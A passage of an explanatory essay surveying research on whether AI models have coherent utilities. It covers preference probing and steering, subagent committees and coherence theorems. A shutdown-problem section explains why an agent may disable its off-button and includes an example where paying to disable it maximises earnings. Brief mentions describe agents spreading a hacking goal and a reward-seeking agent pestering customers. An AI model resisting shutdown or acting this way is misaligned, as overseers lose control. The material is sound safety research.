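The researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were less error-incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more error-incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

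In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as learning the right objective faster than learning to pursue it steadily, and they expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the actions of a determined opponent.

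The paper drew quick criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM complained that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting, and that the paper and its publicity switch between that meaning and the ordinary one. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argued that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. The main experiment groups questions by how long models reason about them, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this also selects harder questions.

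To partly address the worry about difficulty, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about equally accurate but substantially more error-incoherent, so something about long attempts does seem to make mistakes less consistent. But we can learn little about preferences from this. A person who firmly wants to reach the summit may get lost in a different place on every attempt, and a model that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent but may have no preferences. The results support the sceptics only on the narrower point that, when a long task goes wrong, we shouldn't assume the model was steadily pursuing some other goal.

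### Turning a preference up and down

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But a probe may only be detecting facts about the outcome that correlate with the model's preference.

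Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had the models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities. On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. A similar probe on a separate model that only encoded the text of each task did worse. When the researchers told the models "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose largely in line with how much more often the models chose them.

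While Gemma was choosing, they then added the probe's pattern of weights, which they call a preference vector, to its activity for one task and subtracted it from its activity for the other. Depending on the direction and strength of the change, Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to 99% of the time. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. The researchers could push Gemma toward one task and away from the other, whereas the current in the monkey experiments excited the cells for both juices together.

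This is the best evidence so far that something like a utility helps cause a language model's choices. It also comes closest to the mapping Worley wants, because a known change inside the model leads to a predictable change in what it prefers. Gilg and colleagues used a simple linear formula, so the result is less open to the objection that a complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm.

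However, the vector doesn't behave exactly like a utility scale. If it did, pushing a task up would raise its chance of being chosen about as much as pushing it down would lower it, on average over many pairs. With harmless tasks, Gilg and colleagues found that a strong enough downward push on one task controlled the choice completely, while an upward push made little difference. They suggest that Gemma already values most of these tasks about as highly as it can.

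The method also failed to steer Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. In Qwen, the vector may reflect preferences without affecting choices, or Qwen may need a different steering method because its architecture is different. The researchers also found several independent directions that tracked preferences, so they don't claim to have found the single location of Gemma's values.

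### One model, many characters

Language models can play different characters, each with its own preferences. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be evil, the preference vector scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual ranking. Steering the model along the same vector also changed the choices of every character they tested. The characters seem to share some of the mechanisms behind their different preferences.

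A utility function fitted to the ordinary assistant would therefore mislead anyone who used it to predict the evil character. Levine notes that in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents picked up the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. Knowing how those agents ranked outcomes in an ordinary conversation might not have helped much in predicting what they did. This supports the sceptics if we expected each network to have one fixed utility function. Someone who wants to keep the tool can fit a separate function for each character, but must know which character the model is playing.

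A probe trained on Qwen's usual assistant was useless for a version of Qwen that the researchers had retrained to be sadistic. A mapping that still works when a model's instructions change may therefore fail after further training.

### Predicting from choices or from the inside

To distinguish between the views, researchers could fit utilities to a model's choices, find which internal features are associated with those choices, and compare how well the utilities and the features predict its choices when the situation changes. The evil character is a small example. The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil character's, while the probe's readings of Gemma's activity as it played that character had a correlation of 0.24. The probe did better but accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

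This comparison somewhat favours the probe, which got fresh activity from the new situation while the utility function got no new data. A fairer test would let the researchers refit the utility function to a few dozen of the evil character's choices. If the refitted function predicted as well as the probe, the as-if view would be enough for most purposes. If the probe still predicted better, researchers would have a reason to study the mechanism.

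*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a related test that separates a model's utilities from its beliefs. Suppose a model decides which patients need a biopsy, and treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. It should order a biopsy whenever it estimates the chance of cancer to be above 1/10. If we tell it that a missed cancer is only 4 times as bad, the threshold should rise to 1/5, and we can predict which patients will no longer get a biopsy. If the new instruction also changes the model's estimates of who has cancer, the prediction will fail, and separate beliefs and utilities will be a poor description of how the model decides.

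Zhou and Ackerman's competition would be an even better place to use a probe. If the preference vector responded strongly when a model read that winning would bring about its favourite outcome, but the model's essay was no better, the model would have a preference that doesn't affect its effort. A mentalist could still say the model has the preference, but would have to give up the assumption that it motivates everything the model does. If the vector responds only when the model has to answer "A" or "B", the fitted utilities probably describe little more than how the model handles that kind of question.

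## Whether one utility function can describe an agent made of parts

Families, companies and financial markets all make choices, but each consists of parts with different preferences. The same may be true of a single person or a neural network. Even if every part has a utility function, the whole may not have one. Even without one, the whole may never lose anything by trading, which coherence arguments might seem to rule out.

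### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes such an agent as a committee of smaller agents, or subagents, in which every member can veto a change. Suppose a committee has two members and can hold one of three things: A, a slightly worse version of A called A-minus, or B. The members' utilities are:

| | A | A-minus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
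| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The committee accepts a swap only if no member loses. It trades A-minus for A, because both members gain. It never trades A or A-minus for B, because member 1 would lose, and it never trades B for A or A-minus, because member 2 would lose.

No single utility function fits this behaviour. If we treat an unwillingness to swap in either direction as a tie, B must have the same utility as both A and A-minus. A and A-minus must then have the same utility, but the committee prefers A to A-minus.

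We could settle for what Wentworth calls a "weak" utility function, which only has to be right about the pairs the committee does rank. It could assign 1 to A-minus, 2 to A and any number to B. But a forecaster who chose 3 for B would expect the committee to trade A for B. The weak function leaves the ranking of A and B undetermined, even though the committee reliably keeps whichever it has.

Each swap the committee accepts leaves both members' utilities at least as high as before, so no series of swaps can leave the committee worse off. The trader who made three cents from an agent with circular preferences would therefore make nothing from the committee.

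Wentworth argues that a committee with enough members can represent any preferences that don't form a cycle, which makes it a looser description than a utility function. Three outcomes form three pairs, and an agent may be willing to swap one way, the other way or neither way within each pair, which makes 27 patterns. One utility function fits 13 of these, and a two-member committee fits 19. Of the other eight, two are cycles, and in six the agent would make two swaps, such as C for B and B for A, but would not swap C for A directly. With four outcomes, one function fits 75 of 729 patterns and a two-member committee fits 219. A forecaster who allows for a committee therefore has to watch the agent for longer before making confident predictions.

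The committee may also be only an as-if model. Wentworth guesses that a complete brain scan would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other, rather than one. That may be right, but the result about committees doesn't support it, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that people calculate expected utilities.

The parts of a market are actual investors. Suppose a bold investor keeps 80% of her money in shares and a cautious one keeps 20% of his. With $100 each, they own $100 of shares between them. If a run of luck leaves her with $150 and him with $50, they own $130 of shares, even if prices are back where they started. An observer who sees only prices can't explain the difference. The two investors would never agree to reverse the shift in wealth, because she would have to give him $50 for nothing.

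### What the coherence theorems assume

Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* argues against the claim that an agent must either act like an expected utility maximiser or risk giving up something for nothing. He found that none of the theorems people cite for this claim establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't involve avoidable losses. The "Dutch book" results do, as in the earlier example of the weights for heads and tails, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's complete class theorem also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

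Rohin Shah replied that people who describe a theorem in English rarely list every assumption, and that the usual claims are fine once we assume completeness. He and Thornley eventually agreed about the mathematics. The wording still seems worth correcting, because anyone who predicts that advanced AI will maximise utility needs a reason to expect its preferences to be complete.

One money pump is meant to supply that reason. Suppose an agent has the same preferences as the committee, but picks at random when it has no preference. It may swap A for B and then B for A-minus, ending up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences don't require either swap. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it would then refuse A-minus. It loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses, because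 it never preferred A-minus to B.

The veto rule does worse when the committee has A-minus and a trader offers to swap it for B and then B for A. Member 1 vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps A-minus when it could have had A. Thornley's agent looks ahead and rejects any plan that ends with A-minus, because a plan that ends with A is available. It may stop at B or go on to A.

Looking ahead requires the agent to know what it will be offered. If it doesn't know, it may miss a gain, but a utility maximiser may also miss one, for example by not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

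### Whether the gaps survive

Thornley's rule is a form of resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent refuses A-minus because it once had A, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that it is irrational for preferences to depend on the past like this. Thornley answers that a designer only needs to know whether a machine can stick to its plans. The same seems true for someone predicting what the machine will do, since an agent can behave predictably without meeting a philosopher's standard of rationality.

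A more troubling objection is that the rule might complete the agent's preferences in practice. Each arbitrary choice limits what the agent can do later, so after enough of them it might behave like a utility maximiser. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this "trammelling". Petersen first proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a precise rule similar to Thornley's and never choose a plan that is strictly worse than another available one. This holds even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

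If the agent discovers new decisions but no new outcomes, all the gaps remain. If it discovers new outcomes, some gaps can close, but Petersen proves a limit on this. When outcomes divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes, it always remains free to choose between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. In our example, A and A-minus form one class and B forms another, so at least one choice stays open.

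This condition is easy to break. Suppose the committee could also hold C, which both members rank last. The committee can compare C with both A and B, but it still can't compare A with B, so the outcomes no longer divide into classes and the limit doesn't apply.

Wentworth objected that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at the start. Petersen replied that the agent may choose differently if it gets the same options again, and gave the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we know where it will stop but not what it will do tomorrow. One utility function can therefore describe the rest of a plan without predicting what the agent will choose the next time it has the same options.

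### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem by Thornley about why it is hard to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. Under six assumptions, an agent that can influence the button will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself. An agent that valued the two equally would leave the button alone, but the slightest improvement to either would break the tie. A gap in its preferences, where it neither prefers one option nor values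 them equally, can survive such improvements, just as the committee won't swap B for A or for A-minus.

Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have preferences only between "lives" of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning its user $100 before a midnight shutdown to earning $95 by then, but it would have no preference between any life that ends at noon and any life that ends at midnight. With some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it has two plans:

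| Plan | Earnings if shut down at noon | Earnings if shut down at midnight | Chance of noon shutdown | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $10 | $100 | 50% | $55 |
| Spend $5 on disabling it | $5 | $95 | 1% | $94.10 |

An agent that maximised expected earnings in the ordinary way would disable the button. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each length. Disabling the button costs $5 at either length, so the agent does not disable it.

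To train this behaviour, developers would give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, in a setting where it can't remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is then to choose a length at random. Thornley and his co-authors reported in 2025 that this worked for some simple agents.

Thorstad nevertheless argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. The example suggests one way this could happen. If a power cut counts as a shutdown, the agent won't spend $5 on a backup battery either, though its user would probably want it to.

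Incomplete preferences may not be the only solution. Thorstad points out that the theorem assumes the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of what happens as a result. An agent that dislikes tampering for its own sake could have complete preferences and still leave the button alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead considers a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Every act comes with an instruction to shut down or not, and preferences about acts must not depend on preferences about shutdown.

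### An agreement between the members

By 2023, Wentworth had changed his mind about committees after an argument from Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee's members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Suppose our committee starts with A-minus on half of all days and can swap it for B, and on the other half it starts with B and can swap it for A. The members veto both swaps, so member 1 gets an average utility of 0.5 and member 2 gets 1. If member 1 agrees to allow the first swap and member 2 agrees to allow the second, the committee still ends up with B on half of all days, but on the other half it has A instead of A-minus. The averages rise to 1 and 1.5, and the committee now acts on a single ranking, with A first, B second and A-minus last.

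This agreement would be bad for member 2 if the committee started with B on 80% of days, because member 2's average would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. The members draw lots once, when they sign, and member 2 gives up its veto with a probability of only 1/4. Averaged over the possible draws, the committee still has B 80% of the time, and A replaces A-minus for the other 20%:

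| | Average for member 1 | Average for member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Member 2 gives up its veto with probability 1/4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

For each outcome of the draw, a single utility function fits the committee. If member 2 gives up its veto, the committee ranks A above B and B above A-minus. Otherwise, A and B are tied above A-minus.

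Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has an incentive to complete its preferences, which would be a problem for Thornley's approach to shutdown. They offer the argument as a sketch and state its assumptions. The members must have the same beliefs about which swaps will come up, and their bargaining must not break down. They must also think about the future when they sign, even though they judge each later swap by itself. That combination would be odd in a person, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the members' preferences beforehand.

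Thornley replies that the agreement is either unnecessary or unmotivated. If an agent can foresee the swaps, it can plan to make the profitable ones without completing its preferences. If it can't foresee them, it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. This is a strong reply to the claim that agents will complete their own preferences, but a weaker one to the possibility that training will complete them, which Thornley accepts could be an obstacle. Developers who reward an agent only for results may remove the gaps in its preferences without intending to.

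Commenters raised other difficulties. If a boat can rescue only one of two castaways, neither will agree to let the other go, because nothing later could make up for being left behind. Agreements can also be hard to arrange, and when some people have information that others lack, they can't always reach a deal that would benefit everyone.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply their argument to markets. They ask why, if no single utility function describes a typical real market, as most economists think, nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing agreements and taking a share of the gains. High costs and private information are plausible answers, and they may also explain why departments in a company keep blocking each other's plans.

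### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a single agent if a model of it as one agent correctly predicts how it will respond to interventions, even if its members haven't agreed on anything. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, so this test alone would be too easy to pass. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

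Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a common kind of learning program with two parts. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at reward, since the critic tries only to predict accurately and the actor only to get a high prediction. But they prove that, in a simple one-step version, we can accurately model the two together as one agent that maximises reward.

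Modeling an agent as a whole can reveal incentives that are hard to find in its parts. For instance, a program made of an actor and a critic may learn to pester customers for good ratings if its reward is a customer's rating. An analysis of the combined agent would show this incentive to influence customers, but a standard analysis of the actor or the critic alone would not.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never respond to changes elsewhere in the system can't form a non-trivial agent. When the parts do respond, a lot depends on how the group combines their wishes. In the pollution simulation described earlier, one utility function per country worked well when the median vote won and failed when a randomly chosen citizen decided, although the citizens disagreed in both cases.

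### Several functions and a position

The best description of our committee consists of both members' utility functions and a record of what the committee currently has. An observer who has only seen the committee start with B and refuse everything else might conclude that B is its favourite, and predict that it would give up A for B. With the fuller description, the observer would correctly predict that it will keep A. An agent that follows Thornley's rule needs a record that also includes the options it has already turned down.

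One function is still a fair approximation when the members agree about the available options, as our committee's members do about A and A-minus. A company's departments may fight over the budget, yet all prefer a cheaper supplier of the same paper. One function is also enough if the committee always starts from the same position. An observer who only sees it start with B can describe its choices accurately by treating B as its favourite.

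Once the members reach an agreement, one utility function describes the committee for as long as the agreement lasts. But the agreement depends on which swaps the members expect. If our committee went from starting with B on 50% of days to starting with it on 80%, member 2 would want to renegotiate, and the committee would probably stop swapping B for A. A forecaster could predict this from both members' utilities, but not from a single function fitted to the earlier swaps.

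To test whether an agent needs the fuller description, we can give it A and offer to trade it for B, then give it B and offer to trade it for A. If it ends up with A both times, one utility function can describe its choices between the two. If it keeps whatever it was given, we can add a small bonus to the offer, as with the kayak and the horse, to see whether it is only indifferent.
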